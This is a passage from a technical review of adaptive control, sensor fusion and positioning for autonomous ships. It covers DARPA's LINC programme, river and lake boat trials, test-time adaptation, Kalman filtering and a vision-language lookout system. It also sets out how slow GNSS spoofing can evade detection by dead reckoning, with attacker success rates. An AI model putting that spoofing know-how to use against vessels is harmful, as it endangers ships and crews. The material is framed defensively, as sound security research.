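The ship can measure its turn rate with a gyroscope and read the rudder angle from the steering gear. If engineers have measured T beforehand, each pair of readings gives a value y = T·dr/dt + r, which should equal K·δ + b apart from noise. On a graph of y against δ, the readings lie near a straight line with slope K and intercept b. The least-squares estimates are

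K̂ = Σ(δᵢ − δ̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(δᵢ − δ̄)² and b̂ = ȳ − K̂·δ̄,

where a bar marks an average. If the rudder hardly moves, the denominator is close to zero and noise dominates the estimate. Take 100 independent readings with noise of 0.001 rad/s in each y. If the rudder angle varies by about 0.01 rad, the typical error in K is 0.01 per second, a fifth of its normal value. If the rudder varies by 0.1 rad, the error falls to 0.001.

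Control engineers call this required movement "excitation". *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (Mahesh, Paine and colleagues, 2024) lists limited excitation among the reasons it is hard to learn a vessel's whole model in real time. Ordinary rudder movements may not supply it. Suppose gusts keep changing b and the autopilot cancels each one almost perfectly. The rudder then moves while the turn rate stays near zero, so the formula gives a slope near zero, as if the rudder had no effect. To avoid this, the ship can add small rudder movements that do not depend on the wind, though they make its course less steady.

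The estimator must also give old readings less weight, because K and b change. One common method multiplies the weight of every past reading by 0.99 each second. If the ship is suddenly damaged, it takes 69 seconds for readings taken since then to carry half the total weight. A factor of 0.9 shortens this to about 7 seconds, but the estimate then effectively uses a tenth as many readings, and its typical error is about three times as large.

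### One reading with three possible causes

Suppose that the ship is holding course with the rudder at −0.4 rad when the gyroscope begins to show a steady turn of 0.01 rad/s. Damage may have halved K. The wind may have strengthened, raising b to 0.03 rad/s. Or the gyroscope may have developed a constant error of 0.01 rad/s while the ship sails straight. The controller can try more rudder:

| Cause | Gyroscope at −0.4 rad | Gyroscope at −0.6 rad | True turn rate at −0.6 rad |
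|---|---|---|---|
| K has halved | 0.010 rad/s | 0.005 rad/s | 0.005 rad/s |
| The wind is stronger | 0.010 rad/s | 0 | 0 |
| The gyroscope is wrong | 0.010 rad/s | 0 | −0.010 rad/s |

Applying extra rudder reveals the damage, because the damaged ship keeps turning. It does not distinguish a stronger wind from a faulty gyroscope, because the gyroscope reading drops to zero in both cases. A controller that attributes the readings to wind will hold the rudder at −0.6 rad. If the gyroscope is faulty, the ship will then turn 34° a minute while the reading stays at zero. More data from the same gyroscope would not correct this error, but an independent compass would show it within seconds.

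### How far a fixed controller gets

A fixed controller can hold course without estimating K or b. A typical autopilot sums three terms based on the heading error, the turn rate and the accumulated heading error (the integral). While the ship is off course, the integral keeps changing, so the rudder keeps moving until it reaches −b/K, whatever K and b are.

Engineers can prove that this works over a wide range. If the three terms have the gains k_p, k_d and k_i, the standard stability test for the Nomoto equation requires

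k_p·(1 + K·k_d) > T·k_i.

With T = 10 s, k_p = 1, k_i = 0.02 per second and any k_d of zero or more, the right-hand side is 0.2 and the inequality holds for every positive K. The heading error then goes to zero whether K is 0.05 or 0.025. The proof assumes that the equation is correct, that the wind is constant, and that the rudder responds at once and never reaches its limit. The damaged ship's rudder does reach its limit in the example, so the proof does not cover that case. While the rudder is at its limit, the integral keeps growing, and when the wind drops, the rudder stays hard over until the integral has come back down. Designers usually cap the integral to prevent this.

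Designing a controller for a wide range of K compromises its performance. With gains that suit K = 0.05, it corrects for a gust more slowly when K is 0.025. If designers raise the gains to compensate, delays in the steering gear can make an undamaged ship weave from side to side.

### Classical adaptive control

Classical adaptive control is meant to restore the ship's original response as well as keep it stable. Mahesh and colleagues at Aurora Flight Sciences (a Boeing company), MIT and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution use a common form, model reference adaptive control. A reference model predicts how the boat would respond under its fixed controller if nothing had changed. The software compares this prediction with the actual response and uses the difference to adjust a set of weights. It then uses the weights to calculate a correction, which it adds to the fixed controller's command.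 For turning, the correction includes a constant, 21 bell-shaped functions of the turn rate, and a term that scales the fixed controller's command up or down. The weights need not correspond to physical quantities such as K and b.

The usual stability proof uses a scaled sum of the squared tracking error and the squared errors in the weights. Designers choose the update rule so that this sum cannot grow and the tracking error shrinks. The weights may still settle on wrong values if the boat moves too little. Mahesh and colleagues use a textbook proof, which requires that the unknown quantities stay constant, that the thrusters keep some effect in the right direction, and that every disturbance acts like an unwanted thrust or steering command. They acknowledge that a sideways push does not fit the last assumption. Their software ignores very small errors and keeps the weights within a fixed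 range, which stops noise from gradually driving them to extreme values.

They tested the method on a small boat with two thrusters, on the Charles River near MIT in November 2023. The comparison included two fixed controllers. One was an autopilot used on such boats for about seven years, and the other was a newer design that also forms the core of the adaptive controller. The boat followed a set course in ordinary conditions, then with its left thruster at half output, with a bucket in tow, and with a sail raised. The table gives the root-mean-square position errors.

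| Condition | Older fixed autopilot | Newer fixed controller | Adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wind and current | 0.94 m | 0.47 m | 0.45 m |
| Left thruster at half output | 2.54 m | 0.45 m | 0.49 m |
| Dragging a bucket | 1.89 m | 0.57 m | 0.43 m |
| Sail raised | 1.07 m | 0.65 m | 0.59 m |

Most of the improvement came from the better fixed controller. With the weakened thruster, its error was 82 percent lower than the older autopilot's, and the adaptive controller's was 81 percent lower. Adaptation helped most with the bucket, where it cut the error by a further quarter. Mahesh and colleagues conclude that adaptation reduces position error even when the underlying controller already has an integral term. Three of the four comparisons support this, but the paper gives only one set of figures for each controller and condition, so differences of a few centimetres could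 be due to chance.

Two harder trials compared the adaptive controller only with the older autopilot, so the newer fixed controller might have passed both. In the first, the boat followed a virtual canal 8 m wide, and software pushed it towards the bank whenever it strayed from the centre line. Halfway along, the left thruster lost half its output and the sail went up. The adaptive controller brought the boat through, but the older autopilot ran it into the virtual bank. In the second, two boats sailed side by side as if to transfer supplies, while software imitated the forces that draw close hulls together. The adaptive controller completed the task, but the older autopilot failed before the thruster fault and the bucket were introduced.

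### Updating a learned ship model

The Nomoto equation leaves out much of a ship's behaviour, such as how its response changes in sharp turns. A learned model can include such effects but needs new data when they change. *C3D* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Purdue University and the defence company Saab, describes one way to collect it. A neural network converts the boat's velocities into a longer list of numbers that approximately follow a linear rule. The software fits the rule's coefficients by least squares and uses a standard method to derive the thruster commands from them. When a monitor detects a change in the boat's response, the boat makes random movements to gather fresh data. The software then retrains the network and checks the new controller in simulation before using it.

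In simulated and real position-holding tests, this reduced the mean distance error by at least 13.9 percent compared with methods that ignored the change. The random movements are necessary because least squares has a unique solution only if the data vary in enough independent ways. Two rudder angles are enough to estimate K and b, but a model with dozens of inputs needs dozens of independent combinations. A small boat on a lake can move at random to collect them, but a ship with a damaged rudder cannot do so in a narrow channel, where it needs the new model most urgently.

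Guarantees are also harder to obtain. The method behind the monitor can guarantee a limit on the probability of a false alarm, but Li and colleagues note that this holds only for linear systems, so they set their alarm threshold differently. A general proof for the retrained controller would have to cover every model that retraining might produce from future data.

Proving that errors stay bounded becomes feasible if most of the network stays fixed. In *MAGIC-VFM*, Lupu, Xie and colleagues (2024) train a network on data from past drives, then freeze all of it except the last layer's coefficients, which the vehicle adjusts (four in the case of their tracked vehicle). The update rule reduces errors in both predicted motion and path following, and it gradually forgets old values. They prove that the errors shrink exponentially to within a bound, though not necessarily to zero, because measurements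 are noisy and the frozen layers cannot represent everything. The proof alone therefore does not show that a ship would stay inside a given channel, and the tests used land vehicles.

A network can adapt without changing its weights. Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, trained one in simulation on boats with widely varying masses, drag and thrust. One part of the network uses recent movements and commands to estimate how the boat responds, and another part uses that estimate to steer. The boat therefore runs the same software that testers examined, but the software's commands depend on what has just happened as well as on where the boat is.

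Without further training, the network steered two real boats, of 22 and 5 kg, with a mean position error of 4.0 cm on each. The errors were 5.6 and 9.5 cm for a network without this memory, and 4.6 and 4.1 cm for a conventional controller tuned separately to each boat. In a simulated test of a related network, the inference settled within about a second of an abrupt change. These results are good, but the boats moved at only 0.6 m/s, and Jiang and colleagues offer no stability proof. They trained the network with wind and wave forces equal to 10 percent of the boat's available control force. The example ship uses about 65 percent of its rudder just to hold course in the strong wind, so a network trained this way would be far outside its training distribution even before any damage occurred.

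| Choice | What it assumes | Possible stability proof | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller | The ship's response stays within the range the designers chose | Strong: covers the whole range if the equation holds and the rudder stays off its limit | Sluggish or weaving near the edges of the range |
| Classical adaptive control | The equation keeps its form; unknown numbers change slowly | Good: tracking error shrinks, though the estimates may be wrong | Adapts too slowly, adapts to a faulty sensor, or has too little motion to learn from |
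| Updated learned model | Recent data represent the conditions ahead | Limited: possible if only the last layer changes | Needs large movements to relearn; errs in regions with no recent data |

For the example ship, the evidence favours basing control on a well-designed fixed controller and estimating K and b alongside it. The estimates could adjust the gains within a narrow range, but their main use would be to show how close −b/K is to the rudder's limit. A learned correction with a few adjustable coefficients makes sense if sea trials show an effect that the simple equation leaves out.

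### DARPA's programme for unforeseen changes

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the work of Mahesh, Lupu, Li and their colleagues. It funded Lupu's and Li's work through a programme called Learning Introspective Control (LINC), which aims to let ships, ground vehicles, robots and drone swarms respond to events their designers did not predict, such as battle damage or heavy equipment added in the field. In the basic method that DARPA's *LINC* describes, software continually compares a vehicle's behaviour with a learned model of it, checks whether any difference threatens stability or control, and if necessary applies a new control law and informs the operator.

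The call for proposals, DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), divides the control work into three parts:

- Cross-sensor data inference establishes what has changed by comparing several sensors, much as the compass exposes the faulty gyroscope.
- Reconstitution of control learns the vehicle's new response and derives a new control law from it.
- Calculation of dynamic operating limits works out what the changed vehicle can still do safely. For the example ship, this would include the wind in which it can no longer hold course.

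A separate area of the programme covers displays that explain these changes to the operator. According to the call, model reference adaptive control adapts slowly and treats a sensor fault like a fault in the vehicle, which can lead to damage. Aurora and MIT nevertheless built on that method, adding software that estimates the current disturbance and calculates the area the boat could reach in the next moments, which is a step towards dynamic limits. In the virtual canal, this area shrank when the thruster weakened and the sail went up, and it partly recovered as the controller adapted.

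DARPA illustrates the problem with its Suez Canal example, in which a very large ship meets a strong crosswind in a channel. The pilot speeds up to keep control of the steering, but at the higher speed, the water flowing between hull and bank pulls the ship strongly to one side. The pilot corrects, but the pull reverses in mid-channel and the corrections make the ship swing from side to side. It then runs aground and blocks the channel. Speeding up contributes to the accident, although it would help the ship in open water.

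The bank's pull makes b in the steering equation depend on the ship's position and change sign near the middle of the channel. An estimator that averages over the past minute would still be correcting for the bank the ship has just left. One remedy is to write b = b₀ + c·y, where y is the distance from the centre line, and to estimate c as well. DARPA similarly suggests adding terms for the effect to the physical model. But unless an engineer thinks of the term before the voyage, the control system has to learn it while the ship is already swinging.

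The first tests used tracked Army robots at Sandia National Laboratories, and DARPA planned to keep the details of its end-of-phase courses from the teams. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) describes a robot that, after being damaged by high winds, positioned its body like a sail to get up a slope. The agency calls such behaviour a pleasant surprise. An unforeseen manoeuvre would be less welcome from a ship in traffic, because the crews of other ships have to anticipate its movements.

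Purdue University's *Purdue and Saab collaborate on autonomous marine vehicles* reports that a boat still docked after the team deliberately weakened one of its motors, with a safety filter adjusting unsafe commands. The researchers expect their algorithms to work on ships, but so far they have used a small boat on a small lake.

### The FALCON trial

Aurora Flight Sciences calls its LINC system Fast Adaptation and Learning for Control Online, or FALCON. In 2023, Aurora promised that it would converge quickly and need little computing power (*Aurora Develops Adaptive Control Architecture for Unmanned Surface Vessels*). In late 2025, Aurora and MIT tested the system on two uncrewed boats, one 1.5 m long and the other 5 m. The boats had to keep a steady position relative to each other, as ships do when they transfer supplies under way, despite wind loading, thruster failure and simulated suction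 between the hulls.

The trial compared three modes, which Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Demonstrates AI-Enabled Control Systems for Enhanced Maritime Safety* (2026) also describes. Under manual control, a person steered without help. In the AI-assisted mode, the person kept control while the software compensated for hazards. In the AI-guided mode, the person set targets such as speed and position, and the software controlled the vessel to meet them.

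| Mode | Time in the safe zone | Cut in average recovery time, against manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | – |
| AI-assisted | 82% | 34% |
| AI-guided | 94% | 61% |

The safe-zone figures and the 61 percent come from Aurora Flight Sciences, and the 34 percent comes from Unmanned Systems Technology. The 61 percent cut means the AI-guided boat returned to the safe zone after a hazard in 39 percent of the time a person needed. Aurora does not give the times in seconds, the size of the safe zone or the number of runs, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference is due to chance. The AI-guided boat spent 6 percent of the time outside the zone, or about three and a half minutes in an hour, though the testers were creating hazards on purpose.

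The choice of baseline matters more. Aurora compared FALCON with a person, but an ordinary autopilot may also beat a person at keeping station beside another boat, because the task takes constant small corrections. The trial therefore supports automatic control for this task but does not show how much the adaptation contributed. Mahesh and colleagues did include a good fixed controller in the river tests two years earlier, and adaptation added little there. Repeating the FALCON trial with the adaptation switched off would show how much it contributes.

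The boats were also much smaller than most ships. By the usual scaling rule for ship models, times grow with the square root of length, so a recovery that takes 10 seconds on a 5 m boat would take about 35 seconds on the 60 m example ship. Aurora Flight Sciences planned to move on to larger vessels, such as a 24-foot (7.3 m) crewed vessel. It also scheduled another demonstration for the summer of 2026, but no results appear to be public.

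## Adapting perception, positioning and decisions

A ship that steers well can still hit a boat it failed to detect, or run onto a shoal it calculates is a mile away. Perception, positioning and decision-making therefore have to adapt too, and they get less feedback than control does. A gyroscope shows within seconds whether the rudder is turning the ship, but no instrument shows when the cameras have missed a boat.

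### Giving a degraded sensor less weight

The simplest adaptation in perception changes how much weight each sensor gets and leaves every network as it is. Suppose the example ship's radar puts another vessel at 1,500 m with a typical error of 30 m, and its camera system puts it at 1,560 m with a typical error of 60 m. The standard rule weights each value in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. The radar gets a weight of 0.8 and the camera 0.2, so the combined distance is 1,512 m, with a typical error of 27 m. If fog raises the camera's error to 240 m, the camera's weight drops to about 0.015 and the combined distance is 1,501 m.

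The rule assumes that errors are independent. In *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection*, Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues (2022) use it to merge two position estimates from one radar, but acknowledge that their errors are at least partly correlated. When sensors share an error, for instance because they sit on the same rolling mast, the combined value looks more precise than it is.

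Weighting distances does not help when one sensor misses a vessel entirely, so the ship also has to adjust how much a missing detection counts. Suppose a faint radar echo has a 50 percent chance of being a boat, and the camera model detects nothing there. If the model finds 95 percent of boats at that distance in clear weather and never reports a false one, the chance of a boat falls to about 5 percent. If it finds only 20 percent of them in fog, the chance is still 44 percent. A ship that kept using the clear-weather rate in fog would put the chance at 5 percent and dismiss the possible boat.

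The ship cannot measure these rates at sea, but engineers can measure them in trials at different visibilities and store them in a table. The ship then uses the row that matches its visibility sensor's reading. Testers can examine the whole table before departure, though it has no row for conditions nobody tried. Some networks learn how much weight to give each sensor and can react to things no table lists, such as spray on one corner of a lens. But a weighting learned in ordinary weather may fail in a storm, and the network may come to depend on one sensor, as RVFNet did.

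### Adjusting a network to unlabelled images

Test-time adaptation goes further and adjusts a network during use, based on new, unlabelled inputs. Many image networks rescale their intermediate values to a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, using means and spreads recorded in training. Fog shifts those values, and the mildest form of test-time adaptation only replaces the recorded means and spreads with ones measured on the new inputs. If a value now has a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5, the software subtracts 2 and divides by 0.5, so the later layers again receive values in their usual range.

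A stronger form, entropy minimisation, also changes some of the network's weights to make its outputs more decisive. Entropy, −Σp·ln p, measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. If the network gives 0.6 to "wave" and 0.4 to "boat", the entropy is 0.67, and at 0.9 and 0.1 it falls to 0.33. Lowering entropy therefore favours whichever answer was already ahead, which helps if that answer is usually right. If the object was a boat, the network becomes more confident in its mistake and more likely to call the next boat a wave.

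Experiments on image classification show when such errors build up. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) reports that adapting while one class dominates biases the network towards that class, and that accuracy drops sharply when the mix of classes changes. At worst, the network gives every input the same label, which *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) calls collapse. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that very small batches of images and batches that mix several kinds of degradation are also risks.

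All of these conditions occur with a ship's cameras. After hours of empty sea, the network has learned to classify everything as water when the ship reaches a fishing ground. When one camera faces low sun and another has spray on its lens, averages taken over both suit neither. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so even a large batch contains little independent information.

The ship might not notice the damage either. *RDumb* (2023) reproduces the failure in a two-dimensional example with a simple linear classifier, where accuracy first improves and then collapses while entropy stays low. The ship can measure entropy but not accuracy, so it could miss the collapse. A short trial could miss it too, by ending while accuracy is still improving.

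Newer results are more encouraging. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods over 256 batches of small, artificially degraded photographs, though at one batch a minute this would cover little more than four hours of a voyage. In a few cases of mild degradation, where the original network was already accurate, entropy minimisation did slightly more harm than correcting the averages alone. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) prevents collapse by balancing the influence of the predicted classes, but reports that its correction may deteriorate when the mix of classes shifts unevenly, as it normally does for a ship.

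For the example ship, correcting averages separately for each camera is the most defensible form of adaptation. The original network should keep running alongside the adapted one, and the ship should slow down or ask operators on shore if only one of them detects a vessel. Resetting to the original values at fixed intervals limits how much error can accumulate. Entropy minimisation should stay off until someone has tested it on long recordings of mostly empty sea.

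### How a Kalman filter combines position sources

Positioning has an advantage over perception because several independent instruments can provide estimates of the same few quantities. Without GNSS, the ship can use dead reckoning, which calculates its position from a known starting point, the compass heading and the distance covered according to the speed log. This method does not account for movement of the water.

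A Kalman filter combines this prediction with position measurements. It stores an estimate x and a variance P, the square of the estimate's typical error. Between measurements, it moves x forward by dead reckoning and increases P, because the current is uncertain. When a measurement z with variance R arrives, the filter updates both:

new x = x + w·(z − x), new P = (1 − w)·P, where w = P/(P + R).

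Suppose the typical error across the track is 30 m for dead reckoning and 6 m for GNSS. Then w = 900/(900 + 36) = 0.96. If GNSS puts the ship 40 m to starboard of the prediction, the estimate moves 38 m to starboard and its typical error falls to about 6 m.

Engineers also use the difference z − x, called the innovation, to test the measurement. Its typical size here is √936, or about 31 m. A sudden jump of 200 m is 6.5 times that and practically never happens by chance. A basic filter would still move the estimate by 96 percent of the jump, because its R is fixed. Designers therefore add a rule that rejects such a measurement or raises its R. With R at 300², w falls to 0.01 and the same jump moves the estimate by only 2 m.

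The planner also needs P. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys describe the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995. Her GPS antenna cable came loose soon after she left Bermuda, and the unit switched to dead reckoning. The crew did not notice, and the autopilot kept treating the position as a satellite fix. The ship was 31 km off her track when she ran aground near Nantucket.

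Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning, need no outside signal. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed and then position, so small errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.001 m/s² puts the position off by about 180 m after ten minutes. Inertial sensors are therefore better at exposing sudden false movements than slow ones. Sudden movements show up in the innovations, as *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes for smartphones. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) reports that an earlier check of this kind took 15 seconds to detect a false drift of 5 m/s, and that another, using low-cost sensors on road vehicles, took three minutes to detect spoofing. A drift of 5 m/s is nearly the example ship's cruising speed, and an attacker can choose a much slower one.

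### When a false position looks like a current

Slow drifts in a spoofed GNSS position are hard to detect because currents can produce the same readings. If an unknown current of 0.5 knots (about 0.26 m/s) runs across the example ship's course, dead reckoning is 1 nautical mile off after two hours, even though every instrument works. A check that compares GNSS with dead reckoning has to tolerate this gap, or it would raise an alarm in every such current. But a spoofer who moves the false position sideways at 0.5 knots in still water creates the same gap. The autopilot corrects for the apparent drift, and after two hours the ship is 1 nautical mile off its track while its reported position is still on the track.

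The worst-case error is twice as large, because the check depends only on the sum of the real current c and the false drift s, and passes whenever |c + s| ≤ 0.5 knots. If the real current runs at 0.5 knots to port, a false drift of 1 knot to starboard passes the check, and the error reaches 2 nautical miles in two hours. A current forecast accurate to 0.1 knots would allow a tolerance of 0.1 knots and reduce the worst-case error to 0.4 nautical miles.

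A Kalman filter that also estimates the current will gradually include the false drift from GNSS spoofing in that estimate. If the ship then rejects GNSS but keeps the estimate, dead reckoning will continue the spoofer's error. The ship therefore has to go back to an estimate of the current from before the suspicious period.

Bhatti and Humphreys demonstrated such an attack in June 2013 aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, whose captain took part in the experiment. They broadcast counterfeit GPS signals that shifted the yacht's apparent position sideways at 0.5 m/s. The captain steered to keep the apparent position within 200 m of the planned line, which took the yacht itself outside that corridor. Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the recorded data through a detector based on dead reckoning, which raised no alarm during this stage. After they increased the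 drift to 2 m/s, the detector caught the attack before the yacht was 700 m off for four of the five test timings. The yacht's speed log was broken, so they assumed a constant 15 knots. A working log might have improved detection somewhat.

Bhatti and Humphreys also calculated the best performance this detector could achieve. With a limit of 3 km and one false alarm a month, it should test about every 100 minutes. If it tests more often, the change in each interval is too small to stand out, and if it tests less often, the attacker has time to finish between tests. Even at the best interval, the most favourable drift gave an attacker a 67 percent chance of pushing the ship past the limit unnoticed. The chance exceeded 90 percent for limits of 400 m or less and was near zero for limits of 7 km or more. Dead reckoning can therefore protect a ship in the open ocean but not in a harbour approach.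 Bhatti and Humphreys recommend adding a receiver with two antennas, which can reveal that the signals all come from one direction instead of from satellites across the sky.

Spoofing is most dangerous near shoals, reefs and narrow channels. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) cites reports that suspected spoofing caused the container ship *MSC Antonia* to run aground in the Red Sea in 2025.

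### Fixing the position by radar and chart

Near land, the coast provides a reference that does not drift. Dagdilelis and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, locate a ship by comparing the shoreline on its radar with the one on the electronic chart. For each candidate position and heading, their software lays the radar points over the chart and measures how far each point lies from the nearest charted shore. Small distances raise the candidate's score, and the formula limits the effect of a few stray echoes. The software takes the best-scoring candidate as the position, then refines it by matching stationary echoes to charted buoys.

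In the South Funen Archipelago, positions derived from the shoreline differed from GNSS positions with a standard deviation of 61 m, and those derived from buoys with a standard deviation of 21 m. Dagdilelis and colleagues then added a simulated false drift of 20 m a minute, about 0.65 knots, to the recorded GNSS data. In the case they present in detail, one detector using the shoreline positions raised an alarm after 5.8 minutes, when the false position was 116 m off, and another after 9 minutes, when it was 180 m off. Dead reckoning with a half-knot tolerance would have taken far longer, if it had detected the drift at all. The same check works if a jammed receiver keeps repeating its last position, because the error then grows at the ship's speed.

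These detection times are probably optimistic. Dagdilelis and colleagues tuned the detectors on simulated attacks spread across the same kind of voyage record. They aimed for one false alarm a year, or one in about 6.4 million readings, but a single voyage provides far fewer readings than that. Their detectors also compare recent readings with slightly older ones so that changes in the coast do not cause false alarms. A slow enough attack could be mistaken for one of these changes.

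Radar positioning also depends on the coastline. An archipelago has shores in many directions, but off a long straight beach radar gives only the ship's distance from land, not its position along the shore. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that radar and chart often line up poorly because of tides, coarse charts and radar errors, and that many crews do not trust the comparison. They give the range of low-frequency ship's radar as 20 km. Radar can also be jammed or deceived, so its agreement with GNSS is weaker evidence of the ship's position when an opponent can attack both.

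| Source | How the error behaves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | Grows faster and faster | After minutes, with inexpensive sensors |
| Log and gyrocompass | Grows at the speed of the unknown current | On long passages; against slow spoofing |
| Radar shoreline and chart | Does not build up; 61 m spread in Denmark | Far from land; on straight or changing coasts |
| Radar buoys and chart | Does not build up; 21 m spread in Denmark | Where few charted buoys have radar reflectors |
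| Echo sounder and depth chart | Does not build up | Over flat or poorly mapped seabed |
| Sun and stars | Does not build up | Under cloud; with a wrong clock |

Some of these sources depend on GNSS indirectly. A spoofer can mislead a satellite compass along with the position, whereas a gyrocompass is off by only about a degree even if the position is wrong by tens of kilometres. A five-second error in a clock set by GNSS shifts a position taken from the stars by 0.02 degrees of longitude, about 2.2 km at the equator. *AUSLUN* (2026), which uses a hovering drone as a fixed reference point, reports that researchers have also tried lidar, cameras combined with inertial sensors, and maps that the ship builds from its own radar.

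The example ship should use radar fixes near land and dead reckoning between them, and accept GNSS again only after its positions have matched radar fixes for some time. Far from land, the ship has to plan for a position error that grows by up to half a nautical mile an hour.

### Training for variety or replanning with new limits

One way for a planner to handle such uncertainty is to use a policy, a function that turns the current situation into an action, which developers train by trial and error in simulation. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2020 that used this method to teach uncrewed vessels collision avoidance, including the COLREGs. To prepare the policy for unfamiliar conditions, developers vary the waves, sensor errors, stopping distances and traffic between simulated runs. They then search for the policy π with the highest average score, Σp(c)·J(π,c), where p(c) is how often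 they include condition c and J(π,c) is the policy's score in that condition.

The chosen frequencies strongly affect what the policy learns. Suppose the policy cannot tell a tug with a tow from two separate ships. It loses 1 point per run for the time spent giving every pair of ships a wide berth, and 500 points for sailing between a tug and its barge. If tows appear in one run in 1,000, the average penalty for sailing through gaps is 0.5 points per run, so the policy learns to sail through them. If tows appear in one run in 100, the average penalty is 5 points, so it learns to keep a wide berth. If the simulator contains no tows, the policy learns nothing about them, however much the other conditions vary.

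A policy of this kind reacts quickly and does not change at sea. Training on varied simulations can carry over to real boats, as it did for the boat-steering network of Jiang and colleagues. But steering is a narrower task than choosing a manoeuvre in traffic, because drag and thrust are easier to represent with numbers in a simulator than what other crews will do.

Replanning with updated constraints keeps the decision method fixed and changes its limits. In a common version, the planner simulates possible courses and speeds and scores each by collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs and the effort of the manoeuvre. If the ship's stopping distance grows or its position becomes uncertain, the software updates the simulation and the planner discards manoeuvres that are no longer safe.

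Suppose the example ship enters a 3,000-metre-wide channel, must stay 500 m from each edge and has only dead reckoning, with an unknown current of up to 0.26 m/s. The strip in which it can plan its track starts 2,000 m wide and narrows by a total of 0.51 m every second from the two sides. The strip disappears after about 65 minutes, so the ship must get a radar fix, leave the channel or stop before then. It does not need similar margins around other vessels, because radar measures their positions relative to the ship, and an error in the ship's charted position does not affect those measurements.

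An engineer can see why the planner rejected a manoeuvre. Liu and colleagues also consider explicit assessment of encounters relatively transparent, but they add that translating the COLREGs into algorithms remains difficult. For example, the rules require action "in ample time", which a programmer has to turn into a number of seconds. Replanning is the better basis for the example ship because its limits can come directly from measurements such as K in the steering equation and P in the Kalman filter. But it responds only to hazards that somebody has turned into constraints. Without a constraint for diver's flags, the planner would treat one on a buoy as a small obstacle to pass, although the flag means that people may be underwater nearby.

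### Semantic Lookout

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. Developers train such models on large amounts of internet material, so a model may recognise a diver's flag even if no ship detector has a class for it. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model, in a system they call Semantic Lookout, could choose a safe manoeuvre while a remote operator prepares to take over.

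After a separate monitor raises an alert, a network marks the water in the image from a forward-facing camera. The software draws straight paths ahead of the boat and keeps those that lie entirely on water, at least 40 pixels from anything else. It numbers up to 15 of them on the image, with 0 for holding position. The model receives the image and returns a short description of the hazard, its implications, an action and a number. The boat follows the path with that number at 1 knot. It holds position if the reply is late or invalid, and the operator can take over by joystick at any time.

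The tests used 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, but the researchers used an image generator to add the fires and signs to photographs. Another language model scored each description from 0 to 1 against a human-written answer. The best score was 0.87, with a delay of 30 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds. The models had most trouble with small objects. About 64 percent of the replies about diver's flags were in the lowest-scoring quarter of all replies, compared with 1 percent of the replies about fires.

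Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people judged each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent accepted it. They also picked favourites, which gave each scene one to three "best" options. The table compares the best model setting, a majority vote of three GPT-5 replies, with two of the five simple rules that ignore meaning. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

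| Method | Chose an acceptable option | Chose a "best" option | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, vote of three | 68% (52–80) | 48% (33–63) | 16 s |
| Always hold position | 45% (31–60) | 38% (24–53) | None |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% (35–65) | 13% (5–26) | None |

The model made an acceptable choice in 27 of the 40 scenes, compared with 18 and 20 for the simple rules. Its advantage over holding position shrinks to four scenes when only the "best" options count. The intervals overlap, and Christensen and colleagues picked this setting as the best of 21 on the same 40 scenes, which inflates its score. They report that the other rules, such as keeping course or maximising clearance, also did worse than the model. All five rules are much simpler than a real collision-avoidance system with radar.

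In each of the ten fire scenes, a simulation moved the boat along the chosen path for one minute. The model's choices increased the distance from the fire by an average of 3.5 m. Holding position left the distance unchanged, keeping course reduced it by 4.3 m and going to starboard reduced it by 2.9 m. One scene accounted for 19.5 m of the model's total gain of about 35 m, so the other nine averaged under 2 m. In at least one scene, the boat ended up slightly closer to the fire.

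The researchers ran the field test five times in a harbour, using a small research vessel, *milliAmpère*, and a diver's flag. They raised the alert by hand. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, during which the example ship would cover 180 m at cruising speed. The vessel followed the path, then a remote operator took over and docked it. In the illustrated run, the model correctly identified the flag and chose a path that kept clear of the buoy. The test shows that the parts work together, but not how often the model would choose well.

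Christensen and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. The system uses one forward camera, and they tested it in one harbour, without glare, rain, spray or darkness. It chooses once and does not replan, and the safest path may lie outside the camera's view. They accessed the models over the internet, so a ship with a jammed link could not use them. They suggest testing smaller models that could run on board. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

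Three papers from 2026 address related tasks. *WaterVideoQA* covers perception and reasoning that complies with navigation rules, *RiverVLN* covers navigation by vision and language, and *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* covers steering towards a target described in words. The last of these cites the Semantic Lookout study. No repeat of the Semantic Lookout test with more scenes or in bad weather appears to be public.

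### Whether a general model can be trusted with novelty

Christensen and colleagues argue that broad pretraining gives a model knowledge about rare situations that ship-specific data cannot supply. Their results support this for large, obvious hazards. The models could nearly always connect smoke with danger, which no simple geometric rule can do.

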